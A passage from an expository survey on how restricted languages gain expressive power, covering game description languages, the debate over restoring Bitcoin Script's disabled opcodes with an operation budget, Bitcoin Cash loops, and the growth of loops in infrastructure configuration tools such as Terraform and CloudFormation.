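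Thielscher, in *The General Game Playing Description Language Is Universal*, proved that the language extended with these two keywords can describe any finite game with chance and hidden information. Adoption was modest, at least at one competition where four teams wanted to take part and three were able to play, according to Saarland University's *The GDL-II Track*.

Thielscher's *GDL-III* added a third keyword, `knows`, which lets rules depend on what players know, including what they know about each other's knowledge. This makes it easy to write puzzles such as the muddy children, who have to work out from one another's answers whether their own foreheads are dirty. But `knows` had a more drastic effect than the earlier keywords, because it made it undecidable whether a game ends, even if the game has only finitely many positions. Ann may know that Bob knows that Ann knows something, and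 so on to any depth, and Thielscher used this unlimited nesting as the tape of a Turing machine. Players' knowledge can grow in the same way in GDL-II, but termination stays decidable there because no rule can test that knowledge.

### Ludii

Ludii, a newer system from Maastricht University, describes games with words that players would recognise, such as board, piece, hop and line. Its description of tic-tac-toe takes about a dozen short lines. Ludii's designers wanted to put the world's traditional strategy games into a single playable database, and *An Empirical Evaluation of Two General Game Systems* (2019) reports that GDL was not feasible for this. By 2022 Ludii had descriptions of over 1,000 games.

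*The Ludii Game Description Language is Universal* (Soemers, Piette and colleagues, 2022) proves that Ludii can also describe any finite game with chance and hidden information. The proof turns the game's whole tree of possible positions into a board, and a hidden marker moves along it from the first position to the last. Each player has a separate copy of the tree, with a marker on every position that the player can't rule out. The proof relies on two keywords, one for random choices and one for payoffs, that Ludii did not have before version 1.1.17.

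A language can be universal in this sense without being Turing-complete. One that could only list the positions and moves of a finite game would be universal, but every question about its games would be decidable. The lists would be impractically long. The tic-tac-toe tree has 549,946 positions, so with two players and the hidden marker, the board in this construction would have about 1.65 million points. Soemers and colleagues themselves call the method convoluted and unlikely to be efficient for many real games.

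Ludii generates its grammar automatically from its Java source code. *Ludii as a Competition Platform* (2019) concludes that Ludii can in theory support any rule that someone can program in Java. Someone describing a game can use only the words in the current release, but Ludii's developers can add a word with any behaviour by writing a new Java class. The developers can therefore loosen this restriction whenever they choose, and an analysis of the language may need revising with each release.

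## Bitcoin Script and the push to restore its disabled opcodes, since 2010

Bitcoin, a digital currency launched in 2009, runs one person's specification on everyone else's computers, whereas a slow planning problem wastes the time of whoever chose to solve it. Thousands of computers, called nodes, check every transaction (payment). Each amount of bitcoin carries a short program, written in a language called Script, that states what someone must provide to spend it. Miners collect new transactions into blocks, and every node runs the scripts in a block before accepting it.

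Script's instructions, called opcodes, work on a stack of data items. Suppose Alice's coins carry a script that asks for her public key and a signature made with the matching private key. To keep the script short, it contains only a hash of the public key, which is a fixed-length fingerprint. Alice supplies the signature and the key, and each node then runs the script:

| Step | Stack afterwards, with the top item last |
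|---|---|
| Start with Alice's data | signature, key |
| `OP_DUP` copies the top item | signature, key, key |
| `OP_HASH160` replaces the top item with its hash | signature, key, hash of key |
| The script adds the hash it contains | signature, key, hash of key, expected hash |
| `OP_EQUALVERIFY` removes the top two items and fails if they differ | signature, key |
| `OP_CHECKSIG` checks the signature against the transaction | true |

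Script can branch with `OP_IF`, but it has no loops or backward jumps, so each instruction runs at most once and every script finishes.

### Doubling a byte

Bitcoin Script has no loops, which limits how many instructions a script runs but not how much work each one does. `OP_CAT` joins the top two stack items into one, so `OP_DUP OP_CAT` doubles the length of the top item, and n such pairs turn a single byte into 2ⁿ bytes. Forty pairs take up only 80 bytes of script, but Heilman and Sabouri (2023) point out in *BIP 347* that they would produce more than a terabyte if nothing limited the size of an item.

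Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator, disabled `OP_CAT` in August 2010. O'Connor (2017), in *Script Abuse Potential?*, recalls that the same code change, labelled "misc", cut the maximum size of an item from 5,000 bytes to 520. Script lost fifteen opcodes in all: four that joined or cut strings, four that worked on individual bits, two that shifted bits, and five that multiplied or divided.

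The usual explanation for the removal is that `OP_CAT` let short scripts use enormous amounts of memory. Heilman and Sabouri call this folklore because the 5,000-byte limit was already in place. It would have stopped the doubling after twelve rounds, at 4,096 bytes. Recent proposals to restore the opcodes link their removal to the vulnerability CVE-2010-5137. But INCIBE's *CVE-2010-5137* (2012) describes a different problem, in which a transaction containing the bit-shifting opcode `OP_LSHIFT` could crash a node. That crash involved only one of the fifteen disabled opcodes.

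The 520-byte limit does make the worst case for memory easy to calculate. In the exchange that O'Connor joined, Steve Davis asked whether someone could attack nodes with a long run of `OP_2DUP`, which copies the top two stack items. Johnson Lau replied that a script could have at most 201 opcodes, leaving room for 198 copies of `OP_2DUP`. If each copy added two 520-byte items, the total would be only about 206 kilobytes.

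The 2010 change did not affect signature checks, so some blocks can still be slow to verify. Bitcoin Optech (2024) reports an estimate that someone could create a block that takes over three minutes to verify on a modern laptop and 90 minutes on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small, cheap computer. Such a block would use the oldest kind of script, in which many signature checks can each rehash most of a large transaction.

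### What people want the opcodes for

In 2017 someone asked Bitcoin's developers to bring the disabled opcodes back. In *A proposal to reintroduce the disabled script opcodes* (2017), the developer Peter Todd asked for examples of scripts that would use them. Ethan Heilman, who later co-wrote BIP 347, replied that he wanted `OP_CAT`. (A BIP is a Bitcoin Improvement Proposal.)

One use of `OP_CAT` is to build covenants, which are scripts that restrict where coins can go next. For example, a covenant can create a vault, which lets an owner block a thief who has stolen the private key. Jorge Timón suggested in January 2017 that covenants may also be why some people oppose `OP_CAT`.

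In 2021, Andrew Poelstra found a way to control where money goes by joining two strings, even though Script has no opcode for reading a transaction's destination. His method uses Schnorr signatures, which Bitcoin adopted that year. Such a signature includes a number s = k + e·x, where x is the private key, k is normally a secret random number, and e is a hash that depends on the transaction. If k and x are both 1, then s = e + 1, so the hash can be calculated from the signature.

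With `OP_CAT`, a script can join the parts of a transaction, hash them, and build this signature from the result. `OP_CHECKSIG` accepts the signature only if the parts match the real transaction. The script can then require one of the parts, such as the destination, to have a particular value. Like the new option in GNU find, `OP_CAT` is much more powerful when combined with older features.

Heilman and Sabouri list other uses for `OP_CAT`. A script could check one signature against a tree of more than four billion public keys, in a transaction smaller than a kilobyte. It could also verify Lamport signatures, which need only hashing and concatenation and may resist quantum computers, although Bitcoin would need other changes to benefit from that resistance. Researchers have shown that scripts can already perform arbitrary computations on long items without `OP_CAT`, but the method is so expensive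 that in practice scripts compute only on 32-bit values.

Other developers have moved computation off the chain. In BitVM, which Robin Linus published in 2023, an operator runs a program on an ordinary computer and publishes the result. If the result is wrong, a challenger can make the nodes check one small disputed step, and the operator loses a deposit. This escape hatch keeps large computations out of Script, but it is safe only if someone challenges wrong results in time. According to Heilman and Sabouri, `OP_CAT` would let a later version, BitVM2, use smaller transactions and avoid a trusted setup, a preparatory step that users have to trust someone to perform honestly.

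BIP 347 would restore only `OP_CAT`, and only in tapscript, the version of Script introduced in 2021. It keeps the 520-byte limit on stack elements, so a script that starts with one byte and repeatedly joins the value to a copy of itself could double its length only nine times, to 512 bytes.

### An operation budget

In *BIP 441* (2026), Rusty Russell and Julian Moik propose restoring all fifteen opcodes in a new version of tapscript. A stack item could be up to 4,000,000 bytes long, and the whole stack up to 8,000,000 bytes. Numbers could be as long as any other item, whereas arithmetic is limited to 32 bits today. The new version would still have no loops.

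The new size limits would be dangerous on their own. A block can hold about four million one-byte instructions, or two million pairs of `OP_DUP` and `OP_DROP`, which copy an item and throw the copy away. Such a block would make each node copy about one gigabyte if the items were 520 bytes, and about four terabytes if they were two megabytes.

*BIP 440* (Russell and Moik, 2026) therefore adds metering, which counts each operation against a budget and stops execution when the budget runs out. Ethereum, another blockchain, has metered operations since 2015. Under BIP 440, a transaction's budget is 10,000 units for each unit of its weight, Bitcoin's measure of size. A block has a maximum weight of 4,000,000, so a full block gets 40 billion units. A transaction that exceeds its budget is invalid.

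| Operation | Cost in units |
|---|---|
| `OP_EQUAL` on two items of the same length | 2 per byte of one item |
| `OP_DUP` | 3 per byte copied |
| `OP_CAT` | 3 per byte of the result |
| `OP_ADD` | 9 per byte of the longer number, rounded up to 8 bytes |
| `OP_SHA256`, a hash | 50 per byte |
| `OP_CHECKSIG` | 500,000 |

Multiplying long numbers takes much more computation than adding them, because a simple algorithm multiplies every part of one number by every part of the other. Adding two 1,000-byte numbers uses 9,000 units, while multiplying them uses about 3.4 million.

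According to the table, doubling an item of L bytes uses 3L units for `OP_DUP` and 6L for `OP_CAT`, or 9L per round. Starting from one byte, n rounds use 9 × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹) units, which is 9 × (2ⁿ − 1).

| Rounds | Length of the item in bytes | Total cost in units | Smallest transaction weight that pays for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 512 | 4,599 | 1 |
| 19 | 524,288 | 4,718,583 | 472 |
| 21 | 2,097,152 | 18,874,359 | 1,888 |
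| 22 | 4,194,304 | 37,748,727 | None, because the item is too long |
| 40 | About 1.1 trillion | About 9.9 trillion | None, because the item is too long |

A transaction with a weight of 500 has a budget of 5 million units. If it did nothing else, it could run 19 rounds but not the `OP_DUP` that begins the twentieth. A larger transaction could reach 21 rounds before the size limit stopped it. Without that limit, 40 rounds would use up the budgets of about 247 full blocks. The budget also solves the copying problem, because copying uses 3 units per byte, which limits a full block to copying about 13 gigabytes.

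Tapscript already has a budget for signature checks, and Russell and Moik extended it to other operations. In a reply to Julian Moik in *Benchmarking Bitcoin Script Evaluation for the Varops Budget (GSR)* (2025), Russell O'Connor warned against having two separate limits. Miners try to fill each block with the transactions that pay the highest fees, and a second limit could make choosing the best set a much harder packing problem. Moik answered that the new budget would replace the old one. Because each transaction's budget is proportional to its weight, a miner who stays within the weight limit doesn't have to track computation separately.

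The budget also matters to a coin's owner, who may be unable to spend the coin if the only script that can release it exceeds the budget. Because Script has no loops, a tool can often calculate a script's maximum computation before anyone sends coins to it. Russell and Moik say that such analysis can show that large classes of scripts stay within budget for every input.

Restoring the opcodes also brings back details that most people could forget while they were disabled. Script stores numbers with the least significant byte first, but today's opcodes rarely reveal this. A reviewer of *BIP440* (rustyrussell, 2026) expected a bitwise "and" to align two items at the last byte rather than the first. Russell found the confusion enlightening because it came from the opcodes' removal.

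### From possible to profitable

To choose the costs, Moik wrote the slowest scripts he could for each opcode, filled a block with them, and compared the running time with that of 80,000 signature checks, the most a block allows. Those checks take one to two seconds on a modern processor.

The draft first charged 10 units per byte for one common hash, which was too low for some machines. In the forum thread *Benchmarking Bitcoin Script Evaluation for the Varops Budget (Great Script Restoration)*, the Bitcoin developer Anthony Towns estimated that the hash needed about 15 units per byte on his computer, plus a fixed amount for each operation. Russell (2026), in *Submission of varops budget and tapscript leaf 0xc2 BIPS (aka "Script Restoration")*, reported that he and Moik had since raised the charges for hashing and copying. The original budget allowed 5,200 units per unit of weight, enough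 to hash 520 bytes. The current budget is larger, but hashing uses five times as many units per byte, so it covers only 200 bytes.

Russell and Moik tested the new costs on 14 machines, from a Raspberry Pi 5 to recent desktop processors. On every machine, the slowest block that used the restored opcodes took less time than the slowest existing block. This is good evidence that the costs are about right, although such tests cover only the scripts that somebody thinks to build. The comparison is also fairly strict, because its existing worst case takes seconds, while the block that Bitcoin Optech described takes minutes.

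Moik argued that a tighter budget would not stop an attacker, who could use an older version of Script. Towns replied that the worst case matters even if nobody is attacking. Today, a script that takes the maximum time does nothing useful, so only an attacker would pay for it. With the restored opcodes, scripts that take just as long could do computations people want, which would make slow blocks profitable.

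Towns compared this to the size of blocks. Miners had been able to make four-megabyte blocks since an upgrade in 2017, but had little reason to until people began storing images and other data in transactions, as inscriptions. He suggested a limit equivalent to about 13,000 signature checks, based on a block of about 3,300 ordinary transactions, each with two inputs that need two signatures each. The slowest block would then take about 0.3 seconds to verify on a fast consumer machine.

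One defender of the BIPs replied that typical use is far from the worst case, which assumes items of up to two megabytes and additions that always overflow, forcing the node to copy the number. Even if the worst case became common, 80,000 signature checks took only 1.9 seconds on a 2023 laptop. Towns still thought this was too slow, because a cheap server should be able to keep up. He also calculated that one large transaction could take 190 milliseconds to check, so an attacker might delay blocks by sending invalid ones.

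Moik later tested a real application, a set of scripts that verify a cryptographic proof using `OP_CAT`. The scripts took up 72 transactions and 88% of a block, but used only 0.03% of the computing budget and ran in about ten milliseconds. This suggests that some demanding applications would need little computation. However, the scripts' developers wrote them for small items and without a multiplication opcode. Moik expected the other restored opcodes to allow heavier computations, the kind Towns was worried about.

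The lower limit seems safer because limits in Bitcoin are easier to loosen than to tighten. Developers could offer a larger budget in another new version of Script if the first proved too small, but reducing one that proved too large could leave people unable to spend coins they had already locked with expensive scripts. Towns noted that restricting existing scripts can amount to confiscation.

### Where the Bitcoin proposals stand

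Bitcoin has not activated any of these proposals. BIPs 440 and 441 are drafts. BIP 347 has had the status "Complete" since March 2026, but this means only that the specification is finished. The code in *CAT in Tapscript (BIP-347)* (arminsabouri, 2024) would not activate `OP_CAT` even if developers merged it.

Other proposals would restrict Bitcoin further. BIP 54, also called the Consensus Cleanup, would limit signature checks in old scripts to prevent the slowest blocks, and fix three other problems. In July, darosior (2026) submitted code for it in *Implement BIP 54 (Consensus Cleanup) without mainnet activation*, but the code applies the rules only on a private test network. Bitcoin Park's *TUESDAY, JUL28* reports that 42.2% of miners were producing blocks in a format compatible with BIP 54, though this was not a vote for it.

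Opponents of inscriptions made a more drastic proposal. *Reduced Data Temporary Softfork* (2025), which became BIP 110, proposed limiting arbitrary data for a year, on the grounds that bitcoin is money rather than data storage. Its rules would cap most data items at 256 bytes and ban tapscripts from running `OP_IF`. They would also block the unused opcodes and script versions that BIPs 347 and 441 need, so Script could not gain the restored opcodes during that year.

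Luke Dashjr, who supports BIP 110, writes in *Draft BIP* that its rules began requiring miners to signal support on 8 August 2026, and that nearly all miners produced blocks that broke them. He considers those blocks invalid. He and other supporters now follow a separate chain with a different mining algorithm and a lower limit on block weight. The chain most miners continued has neither the restored opcodes nor the new restrictions.

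### Bitcoin Cash

Bitcoin Cash split from Bitcoin in August 2017 in a dispute over block size. It inherited Bitcoin's restricted Script, but its developers have been restoring the language's expressive power since then.

| Date | Change to Script on Bitcoin Cash |
|---|---|
| May 2018 | `OP_CAT`, division and several bitwise opcodes return, with items still limited to 520 bytes |
| May 2022 | Multiplication returns, and scripts can read parts of the transaction directly |
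| May 2025 | A budget for operations replaces older limits, and items can be up to 10,000 bytes |
| 15 May 2026 | Scripts gain loops and functions |

Jason Dreyzehner, who wrote the proposals for the new limits and for loops, wanted the limits in place before loops. The old rules capped the number of opcodes in a script, which works only if each opcode runs at most once. Under the 2025 rules, each operation uses part of a budget that grows with the amount of data the spender provides. An instruction that a loop runs a thousand times counts against the budget a thousand times, so the loop can't exceed it.

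The doubling example fits in a short loop:

```
OP_BEGIN OP_DUP OP_CAT OP_SIZE 8000 OP_GREATERTHAN OP_UNTIL
```

`OP_SIZE` pushes the length of the top item onto the stack, and `OP_UNTIL` jumps back to `OP_BEGIN` unless that length is over 8,000. Starting from one byte, the loop runs 13 times and leaves 8,192 bytes. If the length had to be over 10,000 instead, the fourteenth round would exceed the size limit and the script would fail.

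Loops make scripts shorter but make it harder to predict how much computation a script will use. For a script without loops, a tool can add up the most computation each instruction could need. With loops, it also has to work out how many times each loop can run, which may depend on data the spender supplies later. The budget guarantees that the script will stop, but the owner of the coins needs to know that it will stop with a valid result. BIP 441 avoids this problem by leaving loops out.

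The two chains look like a natural experiment, a comparison that arose without a researcher assigning the groups. They began with the same language, and only one made it more powerful. Researchers can use Bitcoin Cash to check whether independent programs apply an operation budget consistently, which matters because nodes that disagree about whether a script is valid can split the chain. They can also see what people build with the new features and how close real scripts come to the limits. But loops and functions have been in use for less than seven months, so there has been little time to find out.

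Bitcoin Cash schedules upgrades for 15 May and expects every node to install them, while Bitcoin has no such schedule and its developers prefer changes that older nodes can still accept. The people who left Bitcoin in 2017 were also more willing to change the system, so Bitcoin Cash's adoption of these features is weak evidence of whether Bitcoin could adopt them.

Bitcoin has far more money at stake and many more users than Bitcoin Cash, so an attacker or a business has more to gain from finding a computationally heavy script on Bitcoin. This difference is a serious confounder when using Bitcoin Cash to test Towns's objection, which is about what happens when computation becomes worth paying for. If slow blocks became common on Bitcoin Cash, that would be strong evidence against this kind of budget, because they would have appeared despite low demand, but their absence might only mean that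 few people wanted to run heavy scripts there.

A third chain, Bitcoin SV, split from Bitcoin Cash in 2018 and has gone further in undoing the original restrictions. BSV Blockchain's *Historical Opcodes and Chronicle Restoration* describes an upgrade, dated December 2025, that restored previously disabled opcodes and added new cryptographic features. Bitcoin SV may eventually add some evidence about Towns's objection, but it too is a weak test because it has much less money at stake than Bitcoin.

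## Infrastructure configuration: from static files to loops and general-purpose code, since 2011

Infrastructure configuration describes the servers, networks and other services an organisation wants to run. In the declarative style, the user writes the desired result in a file rather than the steps to reach it. If the file lists three web servers and only two exist, a tool creates the third, and running the tool again changes nothing. Amazon Web Services (AWS) launched CloudFormation, a declarative tool, in 2011. Its users originally wrote their files in JSON, a text format for plain data, and can now also use YAML, a similar format that is easier to read.

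Organisations mostly run configuration that their own staff wrote, so a file that never finishes evaluating is usually a nuisance rather than the attack it would be on Bitcoin. The main reason to analyse a file is to find out what a change will do before it reaches live servers. *Configuration Specifics*, a workbook chapter by the engineers who run Google's services, reports that configuration changes tend to become the main cause of outages as a system ages.

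### Three servers, written four ways

Suppose a shop wants three servers that differ only in name. In plain YAML, with the field names simplified, someone can copy the same entry three times:

```
servers:
  - name: web-london
    size: small
    port: 443
  - name: web-paris
    size: small
    port: 443
  - name: web-rome
    size: small
    port: 443
```

A reader can see every server and every setting, and a short script can check that all of them use port 443. But changing the port requires editing three entries, and if someone misses one, no tool can determine whether the difference is deliberate. Google's engineers call this repeated editing replication toil, and warn that the differences that matter are hard to spot among the repeated lines.

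A template removes the repetition. Ansible, a tool for setting up servers that dates from 2012, uses a template language called Jinja. Helm (2015) uses a similar one for Kubernetes, a system that runs applications across many machines. In Jinja, the three servers become:

```
servers:
{% for city in cities %}
  - name: web-{{ city }}
    size: small
    port: 443
{% endfor %}
```

The list of cities is often in another file, so the template alone no longer shows how many servers there will be. The template isn't valid YAML either, so a YAML checker can examine only the output. The template engine pastes text together without checking what it means in YAML. If each server also had a line `country: {{ code }}`, a server in Norway would get `country: no`, which many YAML parsers read as "false".

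Terraform, which HashiCorp released in 2014, has a loop in its own language:

```
resource "server" "web" {
  for_each = toset(["london", "paris", "rome"])
  name     = "web-${each.key}"
  size     = "small"
  port     = 443
}
```

Terraform can check the settings inside this loop because the loop is part of the language. Before changing anything, it also prints a plan that lists each server it will create, change or delete.

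Pulumi (2018) and the AWS Cloud Development Kit, or CDK (2019), let people write configuration in general-purpose languages such as Python and TypeScript:

```
for city in ["london", "paris", "rome"]:
    Server(f"web-{city}", size="small", port=443)
```

These two lines are as easy to understand as the Terraform version. But a later edit could fetch the list of cities from a website or add a server on Fridays. No tool can work out, for every such program, which servers it will request. An AWS CDK program generates a CloudFormation template, and Pulumi can show a preview, so a reviewer can still examine the result of one run.

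| Form | What a reviewer can learn without running anything | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Copied YAML | Every server and every setting | Which differences are deliberate |
| Template | The settings that all servers share | How many servers there are, and whether the output is valid |
| Loop in the language | The shared settings, and the servers if their names are in the file | Values that come from variables or from the cloud provider |
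| General-purpose program | Whatever that particular program makes clear | Potentially anything, including whether it finishes |

### How Terraform gained its loops

Terraform had a simple form of repetition almost from the start. According to its changelog (HashiCorp, 2016), the first release was on 28 July 2014. The second, eight days later, fixed a bug in resources that used `count`, which sets how many copies of a resource to create. Google's engineers use a similar setting to show how programming gets into a data format, because a count of three is not a property of any one server and something outside the data has to interpret it.

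In August 2014 HashiCorp removed some features of the language because it was "too flexible". These were only matters of notation, such as semicolons at the ends of lines, and the same release added a function for joining strings. The language has mostly grown since then:

| Version | Date | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3.0 | October 2014 | Variables in `count`, and a number for each copy |
| 0.8 | December 2016 | Conditions |
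| 0.12.0 | May 2019 | Expressions that filter and transform lists, and repeated blocks inside a resource |
| 0.12.6 | July 2019 | `for_each` for resources |
| 0.13.0 | August 2020 | `count` and `for_each` for modules, which are reusable groups of resources |
| 1.15 | April 2026 | Variables in the addresses from which Terraform loads modules |
| 1.17 | October 2026 | Variables in the requirements for providers, the plugins that connect Terraform to cloud services |

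Users could combine conditions with `count` to write an "if" statement. HashiCorp's *Terraform 0.8* shows a resource whose `count` depends on whether the environment is "production", so Terraform creates it in one environment but not in others.

Loops based on `count` identify each server by its position in a list, so removing one item can affect the others. Suppose the three servers come from the list london, paris, rome, with positions 0, 1 and 2. If someone deletes paris, rome moves from position 2 to position 1. Terraform then plans to turn the Paris server into a second Rome server and delete the original Rome server, although the author only wanted to remove Paris. With `for_each`, Terraform identifies each server by its key, so the plan only deletes the Paris server. HashiCorp gave this as a reason for adding `for_each`, which in this case made plans easier to review.

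Before version 0.12, some users were already generating repeated blocks by exploiting details of how Terraform worked. In its release notes, HashiCorp (2019) described this workaround as common but buggy and offered the new `dynamic` block as its official replacement. Terraform can check the settings inside a `dynamic` block even when it doesn't yet know how many copies there will be. HashiCorp still advised against overly abstract configurations, because too much dynamic behaviour makes them hard to read.

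### What Terraform still restricts

Terraform's loops run over finite lists and maps, and users can't define recursive functions, so evaluating an ordinary configuration always finishes. HashiCorp's *The count Meta-Argument* states that the value of `count` must be known before Terraform performs any remote action, so it can't depend on an identifier that a cloud provider will assign later. This restriction lets a plan show how many servers there will be.

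HashiCorp is experimenting with relaxing this rule. According to Releasebot's *Terraform Updates & Release Notes* (2026), an option in alpha releases lets `count` and `for_each` have unknown values when Terraform makes a plan. A user could then approve a plan without knowing how many servers it will eventually lead to.

HashiCorp's *New in Terraform 1.15* explains that the new module addresses can use a variable only if the author has marked it `const`, which makes its value available when Terraform loads the modules. Even with this restriction, the addresses might be more powerful than intended. If a module could choose itself as the next module to load and pass on a smaller number each time, modules would be recursive in much the same way as C++ templates.

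Terraform has also had escape hatches since its first year. By October 2014 it could run commands on the user's computer or on a new server, and a plan can't show what an arbitrary command will do. HashiCorp announced that version 1.8 let providers supply their own functions. HashiCorp's *Terraform 1.9 enhances input variable validations* introduces a function that fills in a template fetched from elsewhere during a run, so a reviewer who reads only the files in the repository won't see the template's text.

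### CloudFormation's late loop

CloudFormation had no general loop for twelve years. AWS's *Accelerate your CloudFormation authoring experience with looping function* announced one, `Fn::ForEach`, on 26 July 2023. Devoteam's *Let's look at CloudFormation loops* describes the lack of loops as one of CloudFormation's main drawbacks compared with Terraform, a view its writer had held for more than six years, but also calls CloudFormation simpler and far more robust.

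AWS added the loop as a transform, which expands a template into an ordinary one before CloudFormation acts on it. According to AWS, the limits on a template's size and number of resources apply to the expanded version. A loop therefore can't create more resources than a hand-written template could, and any tool that works with the old language can examine the expanded template.

A tool that reads the original file does need to be updated to support the new feature. The SAM CLI, AWS's command-line tool for building and testing some kinds of application, rejected templates with `Fn::ForEach` until version 1.160.0, according to いわさ (2026), in *[アップデート] AWS SAM CLI 1.160.0 で CloudFormation Language Extensions(Fn::ForEach)がサポートされたので試してみた*. That version came nearly three years after the loop appeared. AWS's *CloudFormation language extensions support* explains that the tool still doesn't expand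 loops unless the user turns this on.

The loop also didn't work well with CloudFormation's older substitution function. In the forum thread *foreach loop variable and aws stackname are not working within the same sub function*, a user couldn't use that function to put the loop variable and the name of the current deployment into one string, and had to join them with a clumsier function instead.

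AWS plans to put all future language extensions in the same transform, so a template that declares the transform doesn't show which extensions it needs. A PDDL file, by contrast, lists its features one by one.

### Why configuration languages grow

In *The Configuration Complexity Clock* (2012), the programmer Mike Hadlow uses the hours on a clock to describe a series of reasonable decisions that lead developers back to where they started. At twelve o'clock, they write a program's settings directly into its code. At two, they move the settings to a file so that they can change a tax rate without rebuilding the program. The settings become structured XML at four or five, a rules engine at six and a purpose-built language at nine. Finally, someone notices that the team is writing everything in code again, but in a worse language.

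Hadlow had never seen an organisation go all the way round, though he had seen plenty reach five, six or seven o'clock. He suggested making it easier to release new versions, so that changing the code takes little more effort than changing a setting. This works for values that change over time. But one reader, Graham Poulter, pointed out that some values differ between the places where a program runs, such as the names of the three servers. Writing these into the code would mean keeping a separate version for each place.

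Another reader, Jonathan Gilbert, described a configuration file that had not moved round the clock. The main settings file on his FreeBSD servers looks like a list of names and values but is actually a shell script, and one of its lines runs a small C program to work out a setting. The format had probably stayed the same because it could already run any program, so users had little to ask for.

Kyle Kingsbury, who wrote the monitoring tool Riemann, similarly argues from larger systems that people with complex problems will extend a weak configuration language until it is powerful. The result, he says, is often harder to understand than a powerful language would have been. In one of his examples, a Ruby program fills in a template that produces XML, so the author has to follow the rules of three languages at once. A password containing an ampersand can be valid in Ruby and still break the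 XML. Riemann's configuration files are programs in Clojure, a general-purpose language. Terraform's buggy workaround for repeated blocks fits his argument.

Burns, Grant and Oppenheimer (2016), in *Borg, Omega, and Kubernetes*, trace the growth of configuration languages to gaps in the system being configured. They worked on Borg, which runs Google's applications on large clusters of machines, and on its successors Omega and Kubernetes. Whatever Borg couldn't yet do ended up in its configuration, including default settings, checks on parameters and tools for managing releases. People also wanted to calculate values, such as how much memory a server needs given how many pieces its data is split into. The paper reports that languages that grow to meet these needs tend to become Turing-complete, but have weaker debugging and testing tools than ordinary programming languages.

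*Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (2015) calls Borg's configuration language declarative. The language is a variant of an older Google language, and the biography accompanying Masella's article on configuration calls Google's language "much-despised". While working on one of the company's advertising systems, Masella spent most of his time reorganising configuration files. A language described as declarative evidently isn't always small or pleasant to use.

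Competition between tools probably plays a part too, although none of these accounts discusses it. A company that keeps its language small may lose users to a competitor whose language does more. Devoteam's writer judged CloudFormation against Terraform's loops. InfoQ's *Terraform 1.15 Closes Gap to OpenTofu on Dynamic Sources and Deprecation* (2026) reports that some of that version's main features had been available for nearly two years in OpenTofu, an open-source fork of Terraform.

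These explanations all rest on experience with particular systems. They are good evidence that configuration languages grow, but weak evidence on whether growth does more harm than copying, because none of the writers compares how often mistakes occur in files with and without loops.

### Keeping code and data apart

The data formats have hardly changed, and the loops and conditions are in the layers above them. JSON still has six kinds of value: text, numbers, true or false, null, lists and sets of named fields. Douglas Crockford, who popularised it, removed comments from the format because people were using them to hold instructions for parsers.

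Burns and colleagues recommend making this division explicit by doing the calculations in a real programming language and outputting plain data in a format such as JSON or YAML. Google's *Configuration Design and Best Practices*, another chapter of the same workbook, also advises having both code and data but keeping them separate. Engineers can then load the data into a database to find who uses a particular setting, or check it for errors such as requesting a thousand times more memory than a machine has.

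Reviewers can also use the generated data to check a rewrite. If someone replaces the three copied server entries with a loop, an ordinary file comparison should show that the data is exactly the same as before. This works even if the loop is in a Turing-complete language. But the comparison covers only one set of inputs, so it can't show that the loop will produce the right servers when someone adds a fourth city.

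Generated data stored beside the code can contain secrets or be too long to read comfortably, and two people's separate edits to the code may conflict in the same generated file. Google's engineers therefore commonly generate the data when they build a release, although this makes the concrete effect of a change harder to see during review. No check on the data can establish that it matches what the author meant. For example, Kingsbury observes that a web server will accept a valid configuration that sends visitors to the wrong machine.

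The two Google groups disagree about which language should produce the data. Burns and colleagues favour a general-purpose one. The workbook warns that programs in Python, Ruby or Lua can read local files and may need an intrusive sandbox to give the same result everywhere. Starlark, a restricted dialect of Python, is one compromise. The workbook instead recommends an existing configuration language, even one that seems too powerful, with a style guide to limit which features people use. Rickard, in *Every Sufficiently Advanced Configuration Language is Wrong*, expects the trend to end in general-purpose languages, because each advanced configuration language takes over another part of ordinary programming.

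Google's *Jsonnet* (2015) introduced one of the languages the workbook recommends. It extends JSON with variables, functions and inheritance, and expands into plain JSON that other systems can read. Jsonnet's *Language Design* sets the goal of making everything possible while keeping the language small. Jsonnet is a full programming language, so its programs can run forever, but it doesn't allow unrestricted input and output. The same files should therefore produce the same JSON next month as today, which matters when engineers need to restore an earlier configuration during an outage.

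Jsonnet thus keeps one restriction but gives up guaranteed termination. Google's engineers defend this by arguing that the guarantee offers little protection in practice. In their example, a function called with 100 calls itself twice with 99, each of those calls makes two more with 98, and so on down to zero. The program would finish after about 2.5 × 10³⁰ calls, which would take around 80 trillion years at a billion calls a second. Even plain YAML allows similar growth, because a file can name a value and repeat it. Thirty lines that each double the one before can represent more than a billion values.

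This is a fair argument about running time, but a language that guarantees termination usually allows other kinds of analysis too. In the Terraform example, a tool can read the names of the three servers directly from the loop, whereas in Jsonnet it may have to run the program to find them.

### The end of CDK for Terraform

HashiCorp also tried adding general-purpose languages to Terraform with CDK for Terraform (CDKTF), which it introduced in July 2020, according to Pulumi's *CDKTF is deprecated*. Users could define infrastructure in languages such as TypeScript and Python, and Terraform then created it. HashiCorp announced in *The Future of Terraform CDK* that it would stop maintaining CDKTF on 10 December 2025 because the project "did not find product-market fit at scale".

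HashiCorp gave a commercial reason in its announcement and didn't mention outages or programs that nobody could review. CDKTF's end is therefore weak evidence of a return to restricted languages. It counts against the idea that general-purpose languages will inevitably replace configuration languages, since HashiCorp chose to invest in Terraform itself. But CDKTF also competed with Pulumi and the AWS CDK, so its failure may have had more to do with the product than with what users want.

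Some users wanted to keep it. Thoughtworks' *CDK Terrain* (2026) describes a community fork that has monthly releases and also works with OpenTofu. The fork lets teams keep their existing programs, though Thoughtworks warns that community forks of abandoned products carry long-term risks.

Terraform's own language continued to grow after HashiCorp dropped CDKTF. It gained support for variables in module addresses in April 2026 and in provider requirements in October. Version 1.17 also made Terraform Policy generally available. Organisations can use it to apply their own rules when Terraform makes a plan or carries it out. These rules can catch a forbidden setting whichever loop or template produced it, as long as the value is known when Terraform checks it.

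## Limits on running cost in place of limits on the language, since 2015

Nobody can stop a stuck program by hand on a blockchain, as someone could in a company. Bitcoin therefore left loops out of its scripting language. Ethereum, launched in 2015, allows loops but charges for every operation. Its programs, called smart contracts, hold money and data and can call one another. Programmers usually write them in Solidity, a Turing-complete language, and a compiler translates them into instructions for the Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM), which every node runs.

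### Gas

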